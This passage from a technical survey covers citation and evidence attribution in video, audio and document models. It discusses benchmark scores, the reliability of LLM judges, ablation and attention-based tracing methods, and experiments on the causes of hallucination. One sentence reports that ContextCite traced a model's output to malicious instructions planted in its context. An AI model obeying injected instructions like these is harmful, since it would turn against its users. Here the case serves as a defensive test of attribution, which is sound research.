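| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 41.2 | 56.0 | 23.4 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.8 | 58.0 | 32.5 | 72.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 61.6 | 60.0 | 24.8 | 86.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro answered 86% of the Video-MMMU questions correctly, but its attribution score was only 24.8. There are several reasons to be careful with this result.

First, the sample is tiny, and the two figures probably describe different samples. With ten questions per dataset and one answer to each, accuracy would be a multiple of 10%, so 86% must come from a larger set or from repeated runs.

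The main results also give 24.8 as the F1 score for attribution, but the appendix lists 24.8 as recall and gives an F1 of 34.7. That F1 is also doubtful, because each model's precision in the appendix is identical on both datasets, which suggests that someone pooled or copied the precision values. The safest reading is that the cited segments fully supported about a quarter of the facts.

Some failures are also near misses. In one WorldSense response, Gemini-3-Pro quoted a man introducing a song but cited only the sound at 0:06, which failed because the sentence takes about a second and a half to say. Gemini-2.5-Flash cited 0:06–0:07 for the same words and passed. A user who played the video from 0:06 would have heard the sentence either way, so this failure is less serious than citing speech that never occurred.

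### How reliable the automatic judge is

People needed over half a minute per sentence just to split answers into facts, so Wan and colleagues automated all three steps with Gemini models. They report a correlation of 0.84 between the automated scores and human scores, compared with 0.59 for the next-best judge, a single model that scored each sentence directly. The paper's introduction calls these Pearson correlations, but they match the rank correlations in the appendix. The Pearson values are 0.86 and 0.58, so the conclusion is the same.

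The agreement is uneven, though, with a correlation of 0.97 for coverage but only 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall. Coverage mostly depends on which sentences have a citation, which is easy to detect. The judge is much less reliable on the harder question of whether the evidence supports the fact, and the combined figure does not show this.

On single facts, the chosen judge's precision and recall against human labels were both 72.9%. If these figures describe its "supported" verdicts, it wrongly accepts about as many facts as it wrongly rejects. Those errors would cancel out in an average over many facts, but more than a quarter of the facts it accepts would lack support. The judge may be good enough for comparing models, but it is too unreliable for users who want to check whether a single citation supports its claim.

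A judge's errors can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good citations and 20% of bad ones. A model with 90% good citations would score 74%, and a model with 30% would score 38%, so a gap of 60 points would shrink to 36. Wan and colleagues found little sign of this in their sample, where the gap between models was 23.4 points by the automatic score and 24.4 by the human one.

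A harder problem is that the automatic scores are much higher than the human ones for some models. On a separate sample of 100 questions, the judge found full support for 71.3% of Gemini-3-Pro's facts on Video-MMMU, while people had found it for 24.8%. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the judge found 68.5% and people 32.5%. On WorldSense, the two scores were within about five points of each other for both models. The judge could be lenient even if its scores correlate highly with human ones, because adding 40 points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

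The difference could come from the questions, from how the team calculated the scores, or from a Gemini judge scoring Gemini models too high. The team checked for this bias and found none, since the pipeline ranked the models in the same order as people did. But their tests with a GPT model replaced only the first two steps, and a Gemini model always judged the evidence. Having people score part of the larger sample would help.

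The choice of judge seems to matter a great deal. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) asked a vision model directly whether a video frame supported a claim. The model caught none of the fabricated claims among the 40 tested, which Kumar attributes to the leading question. A small model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another caught 79% of fabricated claims on questions with false premises and flagged no true claims on factual questions.

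Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, tested several judges on claims about video. The judges' accuracy ranged from 22.1% for an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 79.6% for a newer one with 27 billion. A specialized judge called CLUE reached 70.1% with sound and picture together. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even when they are calculated with the same formula.

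### Citing the evidence and getting the answer right

With the automatic judge, Wan and colleagues could test more ways of producing citations. A model can cite evidence as it writes, or write the answer first and add citations in a second pass, which is called post-hoc attribution. These are the results for the two Gemini 3 models:

| Model and method | WorldSense score | WorldSense accuracy | Video-MMMU score | Video-MMMU accuracy |
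|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, no citations | – | 67.0 | – | 86.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, citing while writing | 64.4 | 66.2 | 56.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, citing afterwards | 69.2 | 67.0 | 44.1 | 86.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, no citations | – | 71.4 | – | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, citing while writing | 51.7 | 70.0 | 41.8 | 86.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, citing afterwards | 65.2 | 71.4 | 36.9 | 85.3 |

Wan and colleagues argue that citing while writing slightly lowers accuracy on recognition tasks and often raises it on reasoning tasks, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy on WorldSense fell for five of the eight models and rose for three, while on Video-MMMU it rose for four and fell for four. The largest gain was nine points, for Qwen3-VL-Thinking on Video-MMMU, but most of the other changes were small enough to be noise in a sample of this size.

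The results for adding citations afterwards are clearer. The answer is already fixed, so accuracy can't change. On WorldSense, the second pass found evidence for details that the first had left uncited, such as the color of a woman's overalls. On Video-MMMU, it tended to attach irrelevant moments to reasoning steps. For example, a sentence in an answer about an electrical circuit originally cited the oscilloscope reading that proved its claim, and the second pass added earlier moments, including a generic introductory frame.

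The paper also claims that stronger models tend to answer from what they already know and invent citations to match. It compares the two Gemini 3 models on Video-MMMU. They are equally accurate when they cite as they write, but Gemini-3-Flash scores 56.9 and Gemini-3-Pro scores 41.8. However, Gemini-3-Pro's attribution is slightly better, at 67.3 against 64.5. Its score is lower because it cited evidence for only 63.4% of its observable sentences, compared with 88.2% for Gemini-3-Flash. The problem in this comparison is therefore missing citations, which a user can see, rather than invented ones.

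Sound is harder for models to cite correctly than pictures. On Video-MMMU, the judge accepted 72.8% of Gemini-3-Pro's visual citations but only 41.5% of its audio citations, and the other Gemini models had similar gaps.

Some of the accepted audio citations came from models that can't process sound. Qwen3-VL-Instruct receives only the pictures, but the judge accepted 58.5% of its 58 audio citations on WorldSense, about the same share as for Gemini-3-Pro. It may have guessed from visual cues that someone was speaking and what they were likely to be saying. A citation can be valid even if the model never used what it cites. With citations added afterwards, the same model scored 69.4 on WorldSense, the highest of any model in the main comparison, although it answered only half the questions correctly.

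To separate reasoning from citation more strictly, the team had Gemini-3-Flash write a plan and then carry it out. The plan uses three operations: find an event in the video, describe a segment, and combine the descriptions into an answer. The last operation can't access the video, so the answer must come from the evidence already collected. In some versions the model chose the timestamps itself, and in others a search tool found them.

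Averaged over four versions, the MuRGAT score on WorldSense was 9.6 points higher than when the model cited while writing, but accuracy was 7.4 points lower. The version with the best score, 76.4, answered only 60.0% of questions correctly. On Video-MMMU, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.7% in the paper's reported comparison. For a WorldSense question about how many times a high note appears, the version that searched for high notes and counted the results got too many, and the final step could not detect the error.

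The gain is also smaller when compared with the simpler method of adding citations afterwards, which had already raised the WorldSense score to 69.2 with no loss of accuracy. Planning added an average of 4.8 points beyond that. The planning system also checks, as it runs, whether the evidence supports each step's output. This is close to what the judge tests, so part of the gain may come from that overlap.

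More thinking effort helped the larger model, Gemini-3-Pro, but not Gemini-3-Flash. When the setting went from low to high, Gemini-3-Pro's score rose from 45.6 to 51.7 on WorldSense and from 32.4 to 41.8 on Video-MMMU, and its accuracy rose by 7.4 and 2.8 points respectively. Nearly all of the improvement in its score came from citing more sentences, as citation quality rose by only about one point. Gemini-3-Flash's score fell on WorldSense from 69.7 at the minimal setting to 64.4 at the highest, and showed no clear trend on Video-MMMU. Wan and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning in smaller models drifts away from evidence that others can check, but one model of each size is weak evidence for this.

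### Images, documents and whole videos

Earlier benchmarks tested citations to larger parts of a source. *MCiteBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 3,000 questions about research papers. For each question, the model receives five passages, figures or tables from one paper and must cite the right ones.

On questions that ask for an explanation based on one source, GPT-4o's citations had an F1 of 84.2 for supporting its sentences, but they matched the annotated source exactly in only 24.5% of cases. A mismatch can occur when a model writes true, well-cited sentences that don't answer the question, or cites more than it needs. Some mismatches may be harmless, because another part of the paper may support the same point. GPT-4o was also the judge, and all the models date from 2024, so the numbers are mainly useful for showing how far the two measures can differ.

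*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2025) uses questions that people posted on Reddit with a photo. The model searches a prepared collection of 2.5 million texts and images and writes a long answer that cites what it finds. Its claims were less well supported when they relied on images than when they relied on text. Across different prompts, more informative answers tended to be less well supported, a trade-off like the one in MuRGAT. The model made up less from images when it extracted what each document contains before writing the answer.

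Martin and colleagues' MiRAGE framework is the closest to MuRGAT. It scores reports written from several retrieved videos and, like MuRGAT, splits sentences into small claims. But each citation points to a whole video, so a reader may still have a lot to watch even when the citation is correct. MiRAGE also doesn't filter out reasoning sentences, and treats every claim as something a source should support.

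MiRAGE is stricter than MuRGAT about omissions. It starts from a list of facts that the report should contain, and measures how many of them appear with a citation to a video that supports them. MuRGAT doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with a few safe observations can score higher than a more useful one. Wan and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes scored well by describing one shot at a time, while Gemini-3-Pro lost points when it tried to connect several shots.

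### Newer models

All four models that people scored for MuRGAT now have successors. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EvaOmni*, tested 24 models, some of them much newer, on 1,027 questions about 392 videos. Each model has to give an answer and mark the times of the evidence in both sound and picture. The stricter of their two main scores is

s × min(IoU for sound, IoU for picture)

where s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. IoU is the same overlap measure as for boxes, applied here to stretches of time.

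The best model, Gemini3.7-Flash, answered 79.4% of the questions correctly but scored 35.1%. Dividing the score by the accuracy gives an average overlap of about 44% for its correct answers, measured in whichever modality it located less well. On the questions that require the most complex reasoning, its accuracy was almost the same, at 79.1%, but its score fell to 12.3%, or an average overlap of about 16%.

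These scores aren't comparable with MuRGAT's because they measure overlap with annotated intervals, not whether a segment proves a particular fact. A ten-second citation around a two-second remark has an IoU of only 0.2, although it contains everything a reader needs. Gemini3.7-Flash got 70.8% on the looser score, which counts any overlap as a hit, so it usually finds roughly the right moments but marks their boundaries badly. Human experts scored 94.3% on the strict measure, which is surprisingly high for a test of exact start and end times. Shared conventions about where an interval should begin may partly explain this, but the gap between experts and models is probably too wide for conventions alone to explain.

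## Measuring which parts of an image or recording a model used

A model can cite valid evidence that it never used, so researchers need another way to find out what it relied on. The most direct way is ablation, which means hiding part of the input and measuring how the answer changes.

### Hiding a unit and replaying the answer

The obvious test is to hide a few seconds of a video and ask the question again. But the model may give the same answer in different words, and it is hard to put a number on how much two texts differ. Most methods therefore keep the original answer and measure how likely the model would have been to write it without the hidden part:

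1. The model answers the question normally.
2. Researchers hide a source unit, such as one second of the video.
3. They feed the original answer back through the model one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step they record the probability that the model gives to the next token of that answer.
4. They compare these probabilities with the ones for the full input.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, average the log-probabilities over the T tokens of the answer:

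ℓ(answer | input) = (1/T) · Σ log P(token t | input, earlier tokens)

drop(H) = ℓ(answer | full input) − ℓ(answer | input with H hidden)

where H is the set of hidden units. The logarithms are natural, so a drop of 0.69 means that a typical token became half as likely, and a drop of 0.01 means that it became about 1% less likely.

Leave-one-out hides each unit in turn and scores it by the resulting drop. This takes one extra pass through the model per unit. In Yan and colleagues' tests, that averaged 41 passes for a question about a video, 17 for a sound clip and 16 for a set of document extracts. An hour-long recording cut into one-second units would need 3,600 passes, each over almost the whole hour. *AttriBoT* (2024) collects ways to reduce the computation for text, such as running the passes on a smaller model, but the smaller model's scores match the original model's less closely.

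ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed for text, hides many units at once. It creates random versions of the input, keeping each unit with probability 1/2, and replays the answer on every version. Let v_j be 1 if unit j is present and 0 if it is hidden, and let p be the probability of the answer. ContextCite then finds the weights w that minimize

Σ over versions [log(p/(1−p)) − b − Σ_j w_j·v_j]² + λ·Σ_j |w_j|

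and uses w_j as the score of unit j. Here b is a constant, and λ sets the strength of the second term, which pushes most weights to zero. This suits text because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also keeps the cost down, since the number of versions needed grows roughly with k·log d, where d is the number of units and k is the number that matter. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The passes can run in parallel, and the same ones serve every statement in the answer.

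The method works well when a response depends mainly on one source. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a text and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the planted passage first more than 95% of the time.

Replaying a fixed answer can miss a source's indirect influence. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Hiding the source of the birth year may barely affect the second sentence, because the first one still contains the year. Methods such as VTrace try to follow influence through the text a model has already written.

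### When two seconds show the same thing

Leave-one-out can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a model says that a cyclist's helmet is red, and the helmet is visible at seconds 12 and 13 of the video. These are made-up probabilities for the word "red":

| Hidden part | Probability of "red" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second 12 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Second 13 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
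| Seconds 12 and 13 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Second 30, without the cyclist | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Leave-one-out gives seconds 12 and 13 a score of 0.02 each, because when one is removed, the helmet is still visible in the other. Second 30 ranks above both, although the model depends heavily on seeing the helmet.

ContextCite does better here because a quarter of its random versions hide both seconds. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it fits the log-probability directly and leaves out the λ term. The weight of second 12 is then the average log-probability when that second is present minus the average when it is hidden:

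(−0.11 − 0.13)/2 − (−0.13 − 1.20)/2 ≈ 0.55

Second 13 gets the same weight, so the two together account for the full drop of 1.10. But if the helmet were visible for ten seconds, only one random version in 1,024 would hide all ten, and a set of 32 versions would almost certainly not include one that did. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that their linear fit may fail when many sources carry the same information. They suggest setting aside a few ablations to test whether the fit predicts their results.

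In text this is an occasional problem, but neighboring seconds of video are often nearly identical.

### Blanks instead of cuts

ContextCite deletes sentences, which can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes who "he" refers to from Charlie to John.

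Deleting a second of sound or video also moves everything after it one second earlier. A bell that rings at 0:42 would ring at 0:41, so the model might give a lower probability to an answer with the original time. The join could also add a click or a sudden jump.

Yan and colleagues instead replace each hidden unit with a blank of the same length: black frames for video, silence at the clip's background noise level for sound, a black picture for an image and blank tokens for text. They do this before the model encodes the input, so the timing of everything else stays the same. This also let them run leave-one-out and ContextCite on recordings.

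However, a second of blackness in the middle of a video is an odd input, and so is silence in the middle of a word. The answer may become less likely because of the interruption, even if the hidden second contained no evidence. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues compare the units that a method ranks highest with the same number of random units:

lift = drop(top-ranked units) − average drop(random units)

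For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the top 20% of a sound clip caused a drop of 0.144, compared with 0.075 for hiding a random 20%. The difference, or lift, was 0.069, about half of the first drop. Some of the random seconds probably contained evidence too, so interrupting the clip doesn't explain all of the 0.075.

This comparison removes the average effect of a blank, but blanks may do more harm in some places than in others. Silencing the middle of a sentence is probably more disruptive than silencing a pause, so a method that tends to pick speech could score well just by causing disruption.

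Yan and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden unit's internal vectors with their average. The lift changed little, from 0.069 to 0.078 for sound and from 0.016 to 0.014 for video. This is reassuring, although both kinds of replacement are artificial. The choice of replacement mattered much more for text. Replacing one random passage with blank tokens caused a drop of 0.03, while using average vectors caused a drop of 1.70, which cuts the probability of a typical token to less than a fifth of its original value.

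In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) scramble the picture instead of blanking it. Their method, CARVE, treats each frame as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of every wave and shifts its position at random. The frame keeps its mix of coarse and fine detail, but its shapes disappear. The result is closer to a normal image than a black frame is, but it isn't something a camera would record. Some artificiality is probably unavoidable, because a fully natural replacement would have content of its own.

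One test of CARVE used a video agent that picks out frames, describes them in words and answers from the descriptions. The test reruns the description and answering steps and counts how often the multiple-choice answer changes, so it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. The answer changed in 63.9% of reruns with scrambled frames, but also in 34.6% of reruns with intact frames. Scrambling therefore added about 29 percentage points, less than half of the 63.9% rate.

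The difference of 29.3 points was stable across three runs on 1,258 questions, but it is too noisy to use on a single question. With three reruns of each kind, the standard error at these average rates is

√[(0.64·0.36 + 0.35·0.65)/3] ≈ 0.39

or 39 points, which is larger than the effect itself.

### OmniTrace

All these tests need extra passes through the model. OmniTrace avoids the extra passes by using attention weights, which the model already computes as it writes. For each new token, every attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions before it. These weights control how much information the head takes from each position.

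1. OmniTrace divides the input into units: one second of sound or video, one text passage, or one image.
2. For each token t of the answer, it averages the attention weights over all heads in the last third of the model's layers. This gives a weight a_t(i) for every input position i.
3. It adds up the weights that fall on a unit S over all the tokens of a sentence C:

score(S) = Σ_{t in C} Σ_{i in S} a_t(i)

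4. It compares each unit only with the other units in the same modality, and labels the unit as evidence if its score is at least 1.5 times their average.
5. It joins neighboring labeled seconds into intervals.

The fourth step prevents text from crowding out images, whose scores are on a different scale. It also allows OmniTrace to label nothing. If the four seconds of a sound clip score 0.010, 0.011, 0.030 and 0.009, OmniTrace labels the third, because its score is well above the others' average of 0.010. If they all score about 0.015, it labels none.

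The threshold of 1.5 worked best on development questions about documents. For sound and video, lower thresholds did slightly better, but no other threshold was reliably better than 1.5. The rule also has an arithmetic limit. If equally important evidence fills more than about two-thirds of a recording, no second can score 1.5 times the average of the others, however much the model depends on it.

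### Adding up attention or following its peak

An older way to trace an answer with attention is to link each of its tokens to the input position with the highest weight and count each link as a vote. This can work for text, where a source is only a few tokens, but one second of video can occupy hundreds of positions. If 300 positions each have a weight of 0.001, that second of video receives 0.3 in total, but a single word in the question with a weight of 0.05 would still get the vote.

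Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 questions about videos in which people had marked the evidence. They used AUROC, the probability that a second of video inside the marked evidence ranks above one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. Voting by peaks scored between 0.50 and 0.52, depending on the layer, and summing scored 0.60. When the peak could be anywhere in the prompt, about 98% of the votes went to the text of the question.

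Summing is clearly better for video, but its advantage is less consistent elsewhere. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a version that followed peaks and filtered the votes did about as well as OmniTrace on sound and documents. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, the same version lost 86% of OmniTrace's effect on sound.

Summing also favors large units, because an image has more positions than a short passage. In document sets, the rank correlation between OmniTrace's scores and unit size was 0.51, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out. Dividing the scores by unit size overcorrected, shifting the correlation to −0.60, and made the results worse.

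The length of the units also affects which parts rank highest. When Yan and colleagues used two-second units for video, the IoU between the top 20% and the original selection was only 0.60, and with four-second units it was 0.50. Random rankings would give 0.15.

### How much one pass recovers

These are the lifts for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B when 20% of the recording or two of the 15 document extracts are hidden. Embedding similarity ranks units by how closely they match the answer's sentences, much as a search would:

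| Method | Extra passes (video, sound, documents) | Video | Sound | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0, 0, 0 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 |
| Model's own citations | 1, 1, 1 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.184 |
| Leave-one-out | 41, 17, 16 | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| ContextCite | 33, 28, 33 | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 |
| OmniTrace | 0, 0, 0 | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 |

OmniTrace recovers 77% to 96% of leave-one-out's lift with no extra passes. The 96% is for video, where the lift was only 0.016, meaning that a typical token became 1.6% less likely, compared with about 30% for documents. Yan and colleagues attribute the small effect to neighboring seconds with the same content. The replay may also contribute, since the earlier words of the answer often reveal what was in the video.

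Leave-one-out is also a weak standard for video because of the redundancy problem. When half of the video is hidden, leave-one-out's lift is 0.020, compared with 0.027 for OmniTrace and 0.031 for ContextCite. But for single sentences, OmniTrace recovers only about 60% of leave-one-out's effect on video.

Yan and colleagues chose OmniTrace's settings using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and those settings don't suit every model. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, OmniTrace's lift for documents was 0.105, compared with 0.451 for leave-one-out and 0.248 for embedding similarity. On a larger model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, OmniTrace's lift was well above zero in all three modalities, but there is no leave-one-out result to compare it with.

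OmniTrace needs access to attention weights, so users can't apply it to a model they reach only through a company's servers. It also assigns credit to an image as a whole, so it can't show which part of a photo mattered.

### When the model's own citations do better

Yan and colleagues asked the models to cite their evidence and then tested the cited units in the same way. Qwen2.5-Omni gave a valid source in 82% of its answers about documents, but only 38% of those about sound and 31% of those about video. Of 120 sound answers with a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Asking for citations reduced the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%.

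When Qwen2.5-Omni cited something, hiding the units OmniTrace picked had a larger effect than hiding the same number of units the model cited. The effect was 3.1 times as large for sound and 1.7 times as large for documents, but there was no difference for video.

Citations did better on sentence specificity, which is the drop for the sentence being traced minus the average drop for the other sentences in the answer. On documents, Qwen2.5-Omni's citations scored 0.317, compared with 0.245 for OmniTrace and 0.286 for leave-one-out. This may be because a model attaches a citation to one sentence, while attention also falls on passages that matter to the whole answer.

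These figures come from different sets of answers, because asking for citations makes the model write a new answer, and answers without a valid citation don't count. This can change which method looks better. On MiniCPM-o's sound clips, citations scored 0.114 and OmniTrace 0.047, but OmniTrace was reliably better when Yan and colleagues compared both on the same questions. On that model's documents, the citations really were far more specific than OmniTrace's choices, so it would be wrong to dismiss citations as evidence of what a model used.

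### Learning which attention heads matter

OmniTrace gives all heads in the late layers equal weight, although heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows this with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrated on the three distances in the match report, while two others concentrated on unrelated parts. Averaging over all heads can obscure the useful signal, which may be why plain attention works on some models and fails on others.

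AT2 learns one weight per attention head. It runs random ablations on a set of training examples and chooses the weights so that the weighted attention predicts the measured effects. After that, tracing a new answer needs no ablations.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image. Its system, vStream, traces each step of a model's written reasoning as the model produces it.

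1. A separate vision model groups similar parts of the image into regions, typically between 16 and 128.
2. For each training example, vStream hides random sets of regions 32 times and measures how the probability of a reasoning step changes.
3. It records the average attention from that step to each region, separately for every head. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers per region.
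4. It learns one weight per head, so that the weighted sum of these numbers correlates as closely as possible with the measured changes.

Training vStream takes 2,000 examples and about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the rank correlation between its predicted effects and the measured effects was 0.72, against 0.40 for plain attention. The best gradient-based method scored 0.71 but took 2.6 seconds per ten tokens, about 100 times as long as vStream. Random scores reached 0.31, probably because hiding more of the picture lowers both the predicted and the actual probability. The useful range therefore starts at about 0.3.

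vStream hides a region by blocking the model's attention to it. This leaves the timing and layout intact without a black patch, but the image encoder has already mixed information between neighboring parts of the picture. Some of the hidden region may therefore survive in the positions around it, which would make its measured influence too small.

The learned weights also transfer imperfectly between tasks. On documents, weights trained on mathematics scored 0.54, while weights trained on documents scored 0.70. A more serious problem for tracing hallucinations is that Kang and colleagues trained only on examples with correct final answers. When reasoning led to a wrong answer, the method's predictions became less accurate about 20% of the way through, so the method is less reliable on the errors that tracing is meant to explain.

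Yan and colleagues tested learned weights in OmniTrace too. The weights made little difference on Qwen2.5-Omni, but on MiniCPM-o they raised the lift for documents from 0.105 to 0.432, close to leave-one-out's 0.451. About four-fifths of the learned weight was outside the late layers that OmniTrace normally uses. The attention did contain the information, but finding it required ablations on that model.

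### Connecting single words to image regions

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ERCR, a method that works only on images and doesn't use attention. It passes the model's internal vector at each image position through the layer that normally turns vectors into words. If the vector at a position produces a high score for "umbrella", that position is highlighted on a map for the word.

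A map like this can be patchy, because an object may straddle several positions. ERCR therefore makes maps at three image sizes and averages them. The map may also show traces of earlier words in the sentence, so ERCR subtracts those:

final map = max(0, A − β·C), with β = ⟨A, C⟩ / ⟨C, C⟩

Here A is the averaged map for the current word, C is a weighted average of the maps for earlier words, and β is the value that makes β·C match A as closely as possible. A final filter smooths out isolated peaks.

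On Qwen2-VL-2B, this raised the combined score on photo captions from 39.1 for the best earlier method to 44.5. Most of the gain came from keeping the maps for words like "the" empty, while the overlap with human outlines of objects rose only from 27.4% to 29.4%. Hiding the top 30% of the map lowered the word's log-probability by 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the earlier method, so ERCR seems to find areas that affect the output. ERCR takes 1.2 times as long.

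The tests with outlines and hidden areas used only words that matched a real object in the photo, so they did not cover hallucinated objects. ERCR also rescales each map to make its strongest point 1, so a word with no basis in the photo could still produce a bright spot.

### What people mark and what the model depends on

Overlap with human outlines is a test of whether a map looks right to people, which is different from whether it shows what the model used. Yan and colleagues measured this difference by hiding the evidence that people had marked. These are the lifts, each relative to random sets of the same size:

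| Model | Video, marked by people | Video, OmniTrace | Documents, marked by people | Documents, OmniTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.211 | 0.348 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.334 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.267 | 0.316 |

For the two Qwen models, the human-marked parts of the documents mattered less than the parts OmniTrace chose. For MiniCPM-o, the human-marked parts mattered more, but OmniTrace works badly on that model's documents. The extracts that leave-one-out found for MiniCPM-o had a lift of 0.451, higher than that of the human-marked parts. These comparisons are approximate because the sets differ in size.

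The methods that measure influence most directly match human labels least closely. On Qwen2.5-Omni's documents, leave-one-out scored an AUROC of 0.72 against the human labels and ContextCite 0.74, both below embedding similarity at 0.76 and OmniTrace at 0.83. On video, leave-one-out scored only 0.55. AlHamidi and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between CARVE's scores and how well the agent's frames covered the marked times.

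Some of this gap comes from redundancy. If a helmet is visible for ten seconds and an annotator marks three of them, a model that relied on the other seven would seem wrong. A model can also rely on something a person would never accept as evidence, such as a kitchen in the background when it names the food in a pan. Agreement with human annotators is therefore a poor test of an influence method.

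The disagreement can help trace hallucinations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sources that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model recognized its own errors much better this way than when it had the whole text. The closest result for recordings is less encouraging. Yan and colleagues found that a low share of attention on the sound clip identified wrong answers on Qwen2.5-Omni with an AUROC of 0.74, but they found no such signal for video or documents, or on MiniCPM-o.

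## Identifying the cause of an error in reading or making images

An influence score shows which part of a picture affected an answer, but not why the answer was wrong. A model can depend heavily on the right part of a picture and still misread it. HART's mechanism labels don't help much either, because they are guesses about the cause based on the finished text. To find the cause of an error, someone has to change one suspected cause at a time and see whether the error goes away.

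### Four possible causes of one wrong answer

Suppose a photo shows a cutting board with a small wooden spatula beside it. A user asks, "What color is the knife next to the cutting board?", and the model answers that the knife is brown. This could have happened in at least four ways:

- The image encoder lost the details that distinguish a spatula from a knife.
- The model followed a language prior, meaning an expectation from its training about what usually goes together. Knives often lie next to cutting boards.
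- The question overrode the picture by taking for granted that there was a knife. Researchers call this a modality conflict.
- The model noticed the spatula, but its reasoning drifted. It might have written that someone had been chopping vegetables, so the object must be a knife.

Each cause suggests a different experiment:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | Enlarge the object and ask again | The model now recognizes a spatula |
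| Language prior | Replace the photo with a black picture | "Knife" is still the likely answer |
| False premise | Ask what is next to the board | The model says it is a spatula |
| Reasoning drift | Stop the reasoning after the correct observation and ask for an answer | The model no longer mentions a knife |

None of these results is conclusive. Enlarging the spatula may cut the board out of the picture, which also weakens the language prior. A stricter test of the encoder is to train a small classifier to tell spatulas from knives using only the encoder's output. If the classifier succeeds, the encoder preserved the details needed to tell them apart, although the language model may still have been unable to use them.

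The causes can also combine. One way to measure this is to compare the probabilities of the wrong and right answers:

advantage = log p("knife") − log p("spatula")

In this made-up example, the advantage is +2.0 with a black picture and a neutral question, so the prior favors "knife". Adding the photo lowers the advantage by 2.5, to −0.5, and the model correctly answers "spatula". The leading question then raises it by 1.5, to +1.0, which makes "knife" about 2.7 times as likely as "spatula".

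If these contributions add up, any of three changes would have prevented the error: asking the neutral question, removing the prior (−2.5 + 1.5 = −1.0), or using a clearer photo that lowered the advantage by 4.0 (2.0 − 4.0 + 1.5 = −0.5). The experiments therefore show which changes would have prevented the error, and there may be several.

### Direct and indirect effects

In *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe these causes with a graph. A fusion F combines the text T and the picture V and produces the answer A. In a model that works as intended, this is the only route to the answer. They hypothesize that hallucinations come from shortcuts, in which the text or the picture affects the answer without going through the fusion. A language prior is a shortcut from T to A.

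Statisticians measure a shortcut with the natural direct effect. For the leading question t and the neutral question t*, it is

NDE = A(t, v, F(t*, v)) − A(t*, v, F(t*, v))

where v is the photo and A is a number, such as the advantage of "knife". Only the direct input changes, while the fusion stays as it was with the neutral question. The total effect lets both change:

total effect = A(t, v, F(t, v)) − A(t*, v, F(t*, v))

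In the example, the total effect is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Suppose the advantage is 0.7 when the leading question is combined with the fusion from the neutral one. The direct effect is then 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2, and the remaining 0.3 is the indirect effect, which passes through the fusion.

That combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so researchers would have to splice two runs together. It is also unclear what they should hold fixed. In many multimodal models, the image vectors and the words form one sequence, and every layer mixes them, so fusion doesn't happen in any single part of the model.

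The formulas in Li and colleagues' paper let the fusion, F, change along with the text or picture, so by the standard definition they describe total effects. Total effects can't show whether an error bypassed the fusion.

What they estimate in practice is three directions in the model's internal vectors, using 50 examples from a collection of captioned photos:

1. For the picture, they hide random parts of each image several times and subtract the average of the resulting vectors from the original.
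2. For the text, a GPT model writes a hallucinated version of each caption, and they subtract its vector from that of the true caption.
3. For the interaction, they subtract the vectors for no picture from those for a black picture.

They reduce each set of differences to its main direction. Then, while the model answers a question, they add 0.9 times the first direction to its image vectors and 0.9 times each of the other two to its text vectors. This should push the model toward intact pictures and true captions. The third direction is harder to justify, because neither a black picture nor a missing one contains anything that could help a model interpret text.

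One of their tests, POPE, asks whether a given object is in a picture. In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with the objects in the picture, so a language prior would favor a wrong "yes". Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, which makes it possible to work out the last column from the reported precision and recall. Each cell gives the result before and after the intervention:

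| Model | Accuracy | Says yes when present | Says yes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
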